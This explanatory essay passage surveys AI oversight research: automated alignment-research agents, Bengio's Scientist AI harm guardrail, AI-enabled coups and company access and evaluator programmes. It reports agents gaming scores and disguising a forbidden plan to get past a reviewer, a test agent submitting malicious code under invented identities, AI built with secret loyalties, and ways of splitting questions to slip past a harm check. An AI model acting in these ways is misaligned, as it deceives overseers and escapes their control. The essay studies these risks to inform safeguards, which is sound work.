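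For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their results. The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed. For example, a method that raised the model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect would have closed half the gap.

Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean. With two tests, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%. A method that closed none of the gap on one test would score zero overall, so the agents could not do well by ignoring a test. Someone scoring charters on leaks, delays and privacy could also use a geometric mean, but the score would not reflect any harm left off the list.

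According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best method for each failure also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

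Chen and colleagues compared the AI's methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's general abilities, so the AI needed only a small gain to beat the human ideas.

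Anthropic's summary illustrates the result on deception with figures of 85% for the AI and 20% for human researchers, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. According to the same summary, the AI's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating by the agents. In most cases, an agent had submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. Others copied the format of the tests into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the program that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A question-answering AI that drafts its own rules and is rewarded when inspectors approve them would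 have a similar reason to write rules that win approval.

The agents worked on problems that can be tested quickly. The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has a bolder title, which says that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, without limiting this to well-characterized ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much safety research is hard to check, and that an AI's work on it could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor the AI notice. Charters are hard to check for the same reason, since they may have leaks that nobody has discovered.

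### From games and filters to controllers

Set side by side, the main experiments leave the same part of the problem untested:

| Experiment | Who set the goal | Who judged the result | Who tried to defeat it | Could those it restrained refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koster and colleagues | Researchers, who chose votes | Players | Players could pay in little, but nobody looked for loopholes on purpose | Only by choosing another rule |
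| Tessler and colleagues | Researchers, who chose approval | Participants | Participants criticised drafts but had no reason to sabotage them | The statements restrained nobody |
| Sharma and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues | Anthropic | AI graders using checklists | Paid testers and outside experts | Users could not, but Anthropic could |
| Chen and colleagues | Researchers | Standard tests and automated audits | Automated audits | No, because they were models in training |

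Nobody has tested an AI's advice on people who have both a strong motive to defeat a safeguard and authority over it, as an oracle's controllers would. The testers who attacked the filters had strong motives but no authority over the filters. Koster's players had a small say over their rule, but at most £8 depended on it.

Researchers could get closer to an answer with fairly ordinary methods. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes comparing matched groups of AI agents under different rules, and the same design would work with people. Groups of five could share control of a question-answering AI that helps them earn money. The answers to some questions would let the asker take money from outsiders. Some groups would get a charter written by the AI, some would write their own, and some would have none. Between rounds, any three members could vote to suspend the charter.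 Researchers would measure how much money the outsiders lost, how much useful work the charter prevented, and how long each charter lasted.

In some groups, the researchers should also secretly pay one member to weaken the charter, and let that person question the AI while it is writing. That would show whether the saboteur can persuade the AI to leave a gap, and whether the saboteur can learn how to get around the rules from the AI's explanation of them.

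Such an experiment could show whether AI-written charters last longer than charters people write for themselves. It would provide less evidence about enforcement, because the players know that the researchers hold the money and can end the game, while a government that controls an oracle may have nobody above it with similar power.

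## Scientist AI and checking answers for harm before release, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's filters recognise forbidden kinds of content. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues have instead proposed that an AI forecast how much harm an answer would do. Software outside the AI would withhold the answer if the forecast were too high. The same AI could both write the answer and make the forecast.

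The check is part of a larger design called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, means of acting and goals to be dangerous in the way agents are. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only state probabilities. They compare it to earlier ideas for oracle AIs.

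In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design mathematically and prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system. They report no experiments, and some parts of the design don't yet have a finished method.

### Recording who said what

Language models learn by continuing human text, and they may pick up human motives along with human knowledge. The designers of Scientist AI would first rewrite the text as a record of who said what. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company announces that its product is safe. The record would state that the company said so on a certain date, and leave open whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would count as facts. Even "Hello!" would become a record that a particular person said "Hello!",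 because that claim can be true or false.

Whenever a record contains a claim, the AI must also consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. People could then ask separately whether an expert would say that a charter is safe and whether it is actually safe. An ordinary AI might answer the second question as if it were the first. The Alignment Research Center set out to solve this problem in 2021.

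Bengio and colleagues call this only a partial solution, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't put into words. The AI may also get too little practice at telling truth from hearsay in fields with few measurements. Forecasts of misuse depend heavily on people's intentions and beliefs, such as whether a colonel intends to stage a coup. Bengio and colleagues class these as unobservable, so the AI can only estimate their probability.

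### Weighing the evidence

The central component, the predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true given all the recorded evidence, which statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts from a probability assigned before considering the evidence, then raises or lowers it according to how well each possibility explains the evidence.

Suppose 70% of products like the company's are safe. Companies with safe products announce that they are safe 95% of the time, and companies with unsafe products do so 80% of the time. After the announcement, the probability that the product is safe is

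0.7 × 0.95 ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 73%.

The announcement is very weak evidence, because nearly every company would make it. Then the product fails a laboratory test. If safe products fail this test 5% of the time and unsafe ones 60% of the time, the probability that the product is safe drops to about 19%.

The real predictor would weigh whole theories of how the world works, favoring simpler ones. Nobody can do that calculation exactly, so a neural network would approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, would suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor would estimate how likely each one is. With enough computing power, the answers should approach the posterior, but the posterior can itself be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues therefore call the predictor honest but don't promise that it will always be right.

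In 2008, Yudkowsky objected that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. His objection applies to the Explainer, which has to pick a few useful statements out of countless possible ones. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested training the system to look for short explanations that make its predictions less uncertain. This gives it an aim, but one that concerns its own estimates rather than the state of the world. Their later proof addresses whether a very capable system would keep to so narrow an aim.

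### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Scientist AI's predictor would learn from a fixed body of data, and nothing that happened after it gave an answer could change its score. The counterfactual oracle of 2017, by contrast, earned its reward from later events, but only when nobody had read its answer. Scientist AI's designers may record an answer's effects on the world as data for a later training run, but they may not use them to score the current system.

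They also must not release several versions and keep the one whose answers had the best effects, since this would favour influential versions just as a reward would. This may be the hardest rule for a company to follow, because a firm whose AI gave accurate but unwelcome forecasts would be tempted to replace it with one that customers liked better.

The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its answers, which the harm check requires. The designers only want to prevent it from favoring answers because of those effects. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. Its chance of moving right equals the AI's published forecast, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to give.

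An AI steering the marker toward +10 could forecast a 75% chance of moving right whenever the marker was below 10, and 25% whenever it was above. Left and right are interchangeable in this game, so an AI indifferent to the result would give mirror-image forecasts. If it forecast 75% at +5, it would forecast 25% at −5. The steering AI forecasts 75% at both places, which reveals its preference. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to treat mirror-image predictors alike, though they don't expect a half-trained predictor to give mirror-image forecasts itself.

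An AI could pass the test while steering the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The method also depends on finding futures that are interchangeable in this way, and a coup and a quiet year are not interchangeable. For forecasts about coups, the protection would presumably come mostly from the simpler rule against scoring the AI by its effects.

In the coup example, the government's oracle could forecast a 5% or a 98% risk and be right either way. Under this design, the outer software, not the AI, would choose between these forecasts using a written rule that people can inspect. A rule to publish the less harmful forecast would select 5%. But whoever writes the rule controls the choice, and a minister who would benefit from a panic could write one that selects 98%.

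### The safety proof and its assumptions

Training passes through many imperfect predictors, and one of them might underestimate harm in just the way that lets a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the harm check in place, would make a chosen harm more likely by more than a set amount, compared with never answering any question. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers lie from the posterior overall. They then prove that

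chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines. Showing that R and C are small is harder, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the disasters they consider require many mistakes that fit together. In their example, the predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

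The mistakes would probably be correlated. If 1% of predictors had learned the single false belief that lonely people do better without their friends, those predictors might approve all 10,000 replies, and R would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues present their figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. They also concede that R could be much larger if the dangerous mistakes hardly affected a predictor's overall score.

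They argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm and so does not select for dangerous predictors. Christiano's warning that a capable AI could drift into long-term goals during training implies that C might be large. Researchers could test this by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R or C is small, but finding none would not prove it.

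The result also assumes that nobody chose the training data to produce harmful answers. The data must contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the danger, because the proof measures harm by the posterior and not by what would really happen. The harm check must also work over a whole series of answers when the predictor is as good as it can be.

The argument is much weaker for disasters that need only one modest mistake. A single answer containing the recipe for a pathogen could lead to thousands of deaths without any pattern of errors, so the proof gives the least assurance against the misuse that is hardest to reverse.

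### Misuse by people

The 2026 paper explicitly leaves out deliberate misuse of an honest predictor. It also leaves out questions designed to trick the system and agents that people build around it. A general who asks which regiments would join his coup could get an excellent forecast from a predictor that meets every condition of the theorem.

The 2025 paper discusses misuse more directly, mentioning bioweapons, explosives, propaganda to swing elections, and strategies for suppressing political opposition. Bengio and colleagues also describe how a user could turn a system without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carrying out the step and reporting the result. The user supplies the goal and the memory, so leaving them out of the AI doesn't prevent this.

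They propose having another copy of the system estimate the harm from each question or answer, and withholding answers that are too risky. They stress that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks, and also call for laws, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties.

The main uses that Bengio and colleagues list for Scientist AI are helping scientists, checking the actions of other AIs, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. They do not include advice on its own governance, such as help with writing those laws. Lu and Bengio would have people decide which harms are unacceptable, how much risk to allow and which decisions need human approval. The predictor's forecasts would be part of the evidence that organisations and countries share to judge whether safeguards work.

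The 2025 paper also gives a reason to be careful with Bostrom's suggestion. Asking the AI for a plan of action may bring back some of the dangers of agents, because searching for the plan most likely to succeed resembles pursuing a goal. The plan may also exploit a loophole in the safety rules. A charter is such a plan, so asking for forecasts about human-written charters is again safer. It also suits the design better, since the predictor only gives probabilities for statements that someone or something else has proposed.

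### The rule for withholding an answer

The harm check, which Bengio and colleagues call a guardrail, works with log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For each answer, the outer software does the following:

1. It asks the predictor how likely the harm is if it releases the answer.
2. It asks how likely the harm is if it withholds the answer.
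3. It subtracts the second log-odds from the first to get the excess, and counts the excess as zero if the answer makes harm less likely.
4. It withholds the answer if the excess is equal to or greater than a threshold.

Suppose an asker wants to know how a city's water supply is protected, and the harm being checked for is a mass poisoning within a year. The predictor estimates the risk at 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it. The log-odds rise from ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999) ≈ −6.91 to ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ −4.60, an increase of about 2.31. The software withholds the answer if the threshold is 2 and releases it if the threshold is 2.5. A threshold of 2 allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 7.4, and a threshold of 2.5 by up to about 12.2.

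Log-odds have an awkward consequence, because they measure how many times larger the odds become and not how many extra disasters to expect:

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Excess | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 2.30 | Withhold | Release |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | Withhold | Release |
| 20% | 60% | 1.79 | Release | Release |

In the last row, an answer that raises the risk by 40 percentage points passes at both thresholds, while one that raises it by less than a thousandth of a percentage point fails at the lower threshold. If the harm is a coup, the rule would be strict in a stable country and lax in one where a coup is already likely. The designers could treat all risks below some low level as equal, as the paper does to avoid infinite log-odds. For large risks, they could add a second limit, on the increase in percentage points.

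The estimates will be uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that uncertainty should make the check stricter. One way is to use the top of the likely range. If the risk with the answer is probably between 0.5% and 3%, the software would use 3%. This gives an excess of 3.43, so the software would withhold the answer at either threshold.

The rule also treats withholding as the safe choice. This is reasonable when someone asks about water defences, but less so when a doctor asks how to treat poisoned patients. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Refusing can also reveal information. If the software answers questions about nine pumping stations and refuses to answer about the tenth, a poisoner learns which one to look at. The rule handles this badly because it counts the harm from refusing in the figure for withholding. If a poisoner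 would learn as much from the refusal as from the answer, the excess harm from answering is close to zero and the software releases the answer.

### An oracle that judges its own answers

It makes sense for the oracle to check its own answers, because spotting the danger in a clever answer may take as much knowledge as producing the answer. The 2025 paper requires the checking AI to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and a second copy of the same system meets that condition. The second copy only estimates what would happen if people saw the answer, so the check does not change the answer.

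The drawback is that both copies make the same mistakes. If the oracle overestimates how many officers it takes to seize a capital, it will forecast coups poorly and also underestimate the harm of answering a plotter. Lu and Bengio treat Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several. They would add ordinary software controls, independent verifiers and separate monitoring, some of which should fail in different ways from the oracle. This is a sensible position, but it comes from one of the design's inventors.

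The forecast also depends on who is asking. The same question about a virus may come from a vaccine developer or a poisoner, and without information about the asker, the predictor has to average over everyone who might ask. Recording who said what should help. If an asker writes "I work on vaccines", the predictor can treat this as a claim and account for how often poisoners would write the same thing. Bengio and colleagues also expect some resistance to text that tells the AI to ignore its instructions, because the AI would treat that text as something a person wrote and not as an order. They leave testing this to future work.

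### Harm that builds up over several answers

A poisoner can divide a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Suppose a recipe has two halves, each useless without the other. The first half leaves the risk at 0.1%, so the software releases it. Once the poisoner has it, the second half would raise the risk to 5%, an excess of almost 4. The software will withhold the second half at either threshold if its check takes the first answer into account, but will probably release it if it checks the second half alone.

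Under the definition in the 2026 paper, the check uses a description of the situation that normally includes the current question and may also include earlier ones. The predictor has no memory between questions, a deliberate precaution against hidden long-term plans. The outer software therefore has to keep the history and supply it each time. It also has to combine questions from different askers, because two poisoners could otherwise each request half of the information.

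Even with a complete history of earlier answers, the rule can miss their combined effect, because it compares releasing the present answer with withholding it and takes the earlier answers as given in both cases. Suppose each of ten answers adds 0.5 to the log-odds of harm. With a threshold of 2, the software would release all ten, even though together they add 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises a risk of 0.1% to about 13%.

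The controllers need a limit on the total. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable result. Their proof assumes that the total stays within a limit, and they say that anyone who uses the system must check this separately. They suggest dividing an overall allowance among the answers, either equally or with a running account. With an allowance of 2 for ten answers, an equal division permits 0.2 each, so none of the poisoner's answers would pass. A running account would let four through, bringing the risk to about 0.7%, and block the rest.

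Both methods create new problems. An equal division requires the controllers to know in advance how many answers the oracle will give. With a running account, others may use up the allowance before harmless users get their answers, and a poisoner could do so on purpose to shut the oracle down. If the account resets every month, a patient poisoner can spread the questions over several months. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among such schemes to future work.

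### What people have to supply

If the controllers specify a harm and a proposed answer or charter, the predictor can estimate how that answer or charter would change the risk of that harm.

People have to choose the harms. Bengio and colleagues call this a value judgement and do not try to settle it. Their predictor offers some help with vague wording because it can account for several meanings at once. If "seizure of power" might include a president's lawful postponement of an election, that possibility raises the estimate of harm and makes the software more cautious. But the predictor can't make up for a harm that nobody listed. If the controllers list pathogens and explosives but not coups, the software will release the general's list of regiments no matter how accurately the predictor predicts the result.

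The controllers could ask the predictor what other people would want on the list, but its answers couldn't determine whose fears should count. Bengio and colleagues say that their arguments for accuracy cover only claims that are definitely true or false, and that the AI has no guaranteed way to find out what is morally true.

People also have to set the threshold, which reflects how much risk they will accept in exchange for useful answers. In the water supply example, a utility engineer who needs the information to repair the system would prefer a threshold of 2.5, while residents who drink the water might prefer 2.

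Finally, the predictor can't keep the guardrail in place, because the guardrail is part of the outer software, and whoever runs that software can change it, perhaps for good reasons. Lu and Bengio describe safety tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI agents had internet access and ran without the developer's cybersecurity filters, so that testers could measure the most the agents could do. One agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project and invented online identities to vouch for it. Controllers who wanted a forbidden answer could likewise remove the guardrail, and the predictor would answer them as accurately as before.

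## Getting the people in charge to accept safeguards, 2025 to 2026

Even a correct proposal protects nobody unless the people who run an oracle have a reason to follow it. Those who would gain the most from misusing the oracle also have the strongest reason to resist the proposal.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess the risk that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They think the people most likely to attempt this are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discussed the work with podcast host Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

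The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. A leader could replace these people with AI systems that obey only him, which would be most dangerous in an army. He could also have AI systems built with a secret loyalty to him, which they could pass on to the systems they design. Or he could keep the most capable AI for himself and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, write propaganda and find weak points in the constitution.

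An oracle can't replace soldiers, so the main danger is exclusive access. A general who had it could ask which regiments would join him in a coup, and he may not need many. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Secret loyalty is a smaller danger, because a truthful oracle couldn't lie for the person it served, though it could still decline to tell anyone else about that person's plans.

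An online summary of the report ends with a short story that begins in 2030. Nathan Reeves, who leads a US government AI project, fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He later has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Reeves's worry that other people will misuse the AI is close to the one Bostrom had in mind in 2005. The advice goes wrong because one man decides what the problem is and nobody else sees the AI's answer.

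Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards such as audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring for suspicious use, and security against insiders who tamper with training. They admit a powerful leader could remove many of these on the way to taking power. But they think that no single person can remove certain safeguards, such as government oversight, and that a leader may consider a coup only when he sees a clear opportunity. Government oversight is a weak protection, though, when the head of the government is the plotter. The three also argue that powerful people have good reason to support strong limits while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

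Some readers of the report's online summary doubted that leaders would respond this way. One imagined leaders putting their allies in charge of AI companies, so that anyone who took power would be on their side. The reply was that only one small group can win, that any given person is unlikely to be in it, and that allies often turn on each other. Another reader agreed but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept installing dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

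Another objection was that a coup by people might prevent a much worse takeover by AI. If the coup were only a tenth as bad as the takeover, preventing it might do more harm than good. A defender of the report replied that anyone attempting such a coup would take reckless risks with AI, for example by training it to hide its loyalties from auditors or by following plans they did not fully understand. That seems right, and the same safeguards often help against both dangers.

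*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more sceptical that concentrated power leads to disaster. To show that it does, one would have to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail. Courts, voters and rival officials may still stop the owner of the only oracle from taking over a country. Wider access is not automatically safe either, since it may be harder to monitor.

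### Who guards the guardians

Economists have a theory of when people in authority will obey their own rules. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's Nobel lecture (2007), begins with two ancient opinions. The Roman poet Juvenal doubted that guards could be trusted, while a speaker in Plato's *Republic* found it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought the main question was how far oversight could work.

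Later in the lecture, Hurwicz argued that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only his own choice, does not enforce itself. The usual analysis includes only the moves that the rules allow, and people can also cheat.

Suppose a charter lets five controllers vote on each question, and none of them would gain by voting differently. One of them could still break the charter by copying the model, editing the log or quietly raising the guardrail's threshold. The charter is self-enforcing only if each controller does better by following it than by breaking it.

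Hurwicz considered a stricter test, in which obeying the rules is the better choice whatever everyone else does. He thought it was too strict, because a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying when everyone else cheats. The weaker test is more realistic, but a charter that passes only that test is fragile. Five controllers may follow it for years because each expects the others to, then abandon it within a week of hearing that one has broken it.

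Rules also need money, information and legal authority. A charter that requires outside review of every question has no effect if nobody pays the reviewers or shows them the questions.

Juvenal's question suggests an endless chain in which every guard needs another guard. Hurwicz described several ways to end it:

- A physical device can do some of the work. His example was a car park with spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. An oracle could similarly run on a machine that needs several keys, though someone would still have to maintain the machine.
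- Some people with power or public respect won't tolerate corruption. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they were perhaps rare but did exist.
- Voters can dismiss corrupt officials. The officials enforce the law on the voters, and the voters watch the officials, so the chain becomes a loop.
- Ambition can lead people to enforce the rules. In one agency, members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation. The arrests helped those officials' careers.

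He also described a circle of three guards, in which guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The circle works if being watched keeps each guard honest, but it fails if all three conspire.

None of this guarantees success, and Hurwicz gave Prohibition as an example of a law that nobody ever effectively enforced. An oracle could make success less likely, because a ruler could use it against the people who are supposed to stop him. He could ask it which judges are most likely to resist him, or what would persuade voters to keep him in office. The people watching him need access to the oracle too, or at least to a record of his questions.

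### When misuse pays

A simple calculation shows how much watching a charter needs. Say a controller gains G if he misuses the oracle and nobody catches him, and loses L if somebody does. If p is the chance that somebody catches him, his expected gain is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is zero or less when p is at least G ÷ (G + L), so misuse then does not pay. Here are some invented numbers:

| Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Chance of detection needed |
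|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 200 | 30 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% |

A clerk who sells a few answers might gain 10, and a minister who uses the oracle to stay in office for life might gain 1,000. A powerful oracle raises the gain from misuse, but it can also help overseers search records and spot suspicious patterns of questions. Suppose overseers used to catch half of all misuse, which was more than enough to deter it when the gain was 10 and the penalty for being caught was 30. If the oracle raises the gain to 1,000 and the share caught to 90%, misuse becomes worthwhile despite the better oversight, with an expected gain of 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 30 = 73.

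A heavier penalty would help, as the last row shows, but it is hard to impose on a ruler. If his coup succeeds, nobody will be able to punish him, so p should include only detection early enough to stop him. The loss, L, should include only what misuse adds to what he would suffer anyway. A minister who expects to go to prison as soon as he leaves office may have almost nothing more to lose. In that case, L is close to zero and the required chance of detection is close to 100%.

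Limiting the gain may be easier. If a charter requires each controller to show the others his questions every day, he may get only a few useful answers before someone objects. If that reduced his gain from 1,000 to 200, overseers who catch 90% of misuse would be good enough.

The overseers may also sell their silence. A misuser who stands to gain 1,000 or lose 30 would pay up to 1,030 to keep his secret. Suppose the charter pays 300 to each overseer who exposes him. He could match that reward for three overseers (900) but not for four (1,200). So it helps if several people independently hold the evidence and each gains by revealing it, as the officials did in Hurwicz's sting operation.

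The formula doesn't account for conscience or fear. Many controllers would never misuse an oracle, and others would refuse to take even a small risk of prison. But a charter has to work even when a controller is tempted, and someone planning misuse may overestimate their chances of getting away with it.

### A charter with five trustees

One way to limit any single controller is to appoint five trustees and put a question to the oracle only if at least three approve. Suppose each trustee has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance that at least three are corrupt is

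10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

This is far better than trusting one person, who would be corrupt 10% of the time. But it depends heavily on the trustees being independent. If there is also a 5% chance that one patron controls all five, the total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8%.

Nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the patron. Requiring all five trustees to approve would lower the figure only to 5.0%, and it would make the oracle harder to use. If each trustee has a 10% chance of blocking a good question, out of caution or a grudge, all five will approve it only 59% of the time, while at least three will approve it 99% of the time.

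Reducing the patron's chance of control from 5% to 1% would lower the total to about 1.8%. The charter should therefore set out carefully who appoints, pays and can dismiss the trustees. Five professors whose salaries all come from the same ministry are less independent than they look. Trustees from a court, an opposition party, a trade union, a foreign university and the company that built the oracle would be harder for one person to control.

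An oracle could probably do this arithmetic easily, and might find dependencies between trustees that nobody else had noticed. But the arithmetic covers only the trustees' votes, and an engineer who can start the machine without the trustees can ask his question without getting three of them to approve it.

### Restricted access for customers

In 2026, AI companies began to limit who could use some of their most capable models. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, to defend against hackers. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was worried about an increase in large AI-driven cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and says over 40 other organisations received access.

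Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), and required them to meet security standards before starting. On October 6, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) describes. Researchers with a record of reporting software flaws can apply for the Defense level, while only organisations can apply for the Red Team level, which allows authorised attempts to break into systems. The Specialized level has the fewest restrictions and covers tests of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each of its members.

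The programme has apparently done a lot of good. Reuters reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is much larger. A safeguard has to leave an oracle useful, and here even a fairly small group of users found many flaws.

In June, Anthropic also began to offer one model with two levels of safeguards. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, the public got Claude Fable 5, while vetted defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some key safeguards. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable 5.1 refuses risky cybersecurity and life sciences requests or passes them to other Claude models, while Mythos 5.1 is less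 strict. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version that is also open only to vetted organisations, because its cybersecurity and biology skills could do harm as well as good.

OpenAI did something similar with its GPT-6 Astra model. In September 2026, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

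These programmes restrict what customers can get from a model. A thief with an ordinary account is refused an answer that a power company's security team might get, and screening may also keep advice meant for defenders away from attackers. But a company that can offer the same model with and without a safeguard can also use the unsafeguarded version itself. Companies also judge when their own safeguards are ready. At the start of June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of models like Mythos. It released Fable 5 on June 9. That may well have been the right decision, but a company that wanted to release a model too early could also declare its own safeguards ready.

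The government's role also needs watching, because it helps decide who gets the least restricted access and is also a customer. ITPro reported that Anthropic supplies US national security organisations with custom models that have modified guardrails. The company and the government are not always on the same side, since the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute. Some conflict between them is useful for a charter because it makes one patron less likely to control both.

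Any such limit may also not last long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

### Promises by the companies about themselves

Anthropic's promise to pause is a better test of whether a controller will restrain itself. The company had pledged to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

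Anthropic changed the policy openly, so better detection would not have prevented this. In Hurwicz's terms, the change was a legal move, since the company had written the rule and could rewrite it. The decision can be defended, because if one careful company pauses and its rivals don't, the rivals take the lead and the world may be no safer. But this is the same competitive pressure that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned would push an oracle's first owners to take fewer precautions.

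Outside evaluators can at least make it harder for a company to break a promise secretly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting evaluators work inside it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. It adds that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

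In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started receiving this kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

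Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets might leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Experts were still concerned about the companies choosing their own reviewers.

Practitioners disagreed about how much the arrangement would achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the sort of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit such a company and will inevitably leave some things unreviewed. He also criticised Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, because large banks get whole teams of examiners.

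METR's work raises the chance of detection but does little directly to increase the penalty. METR can publish a finding, but customers, employees or a government then have to act on it. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR also lacks access to customer data, so it presumably can't see what a powerful customer asks. If an official used the model to plan arrests, six evaluators inside the company might never find out.

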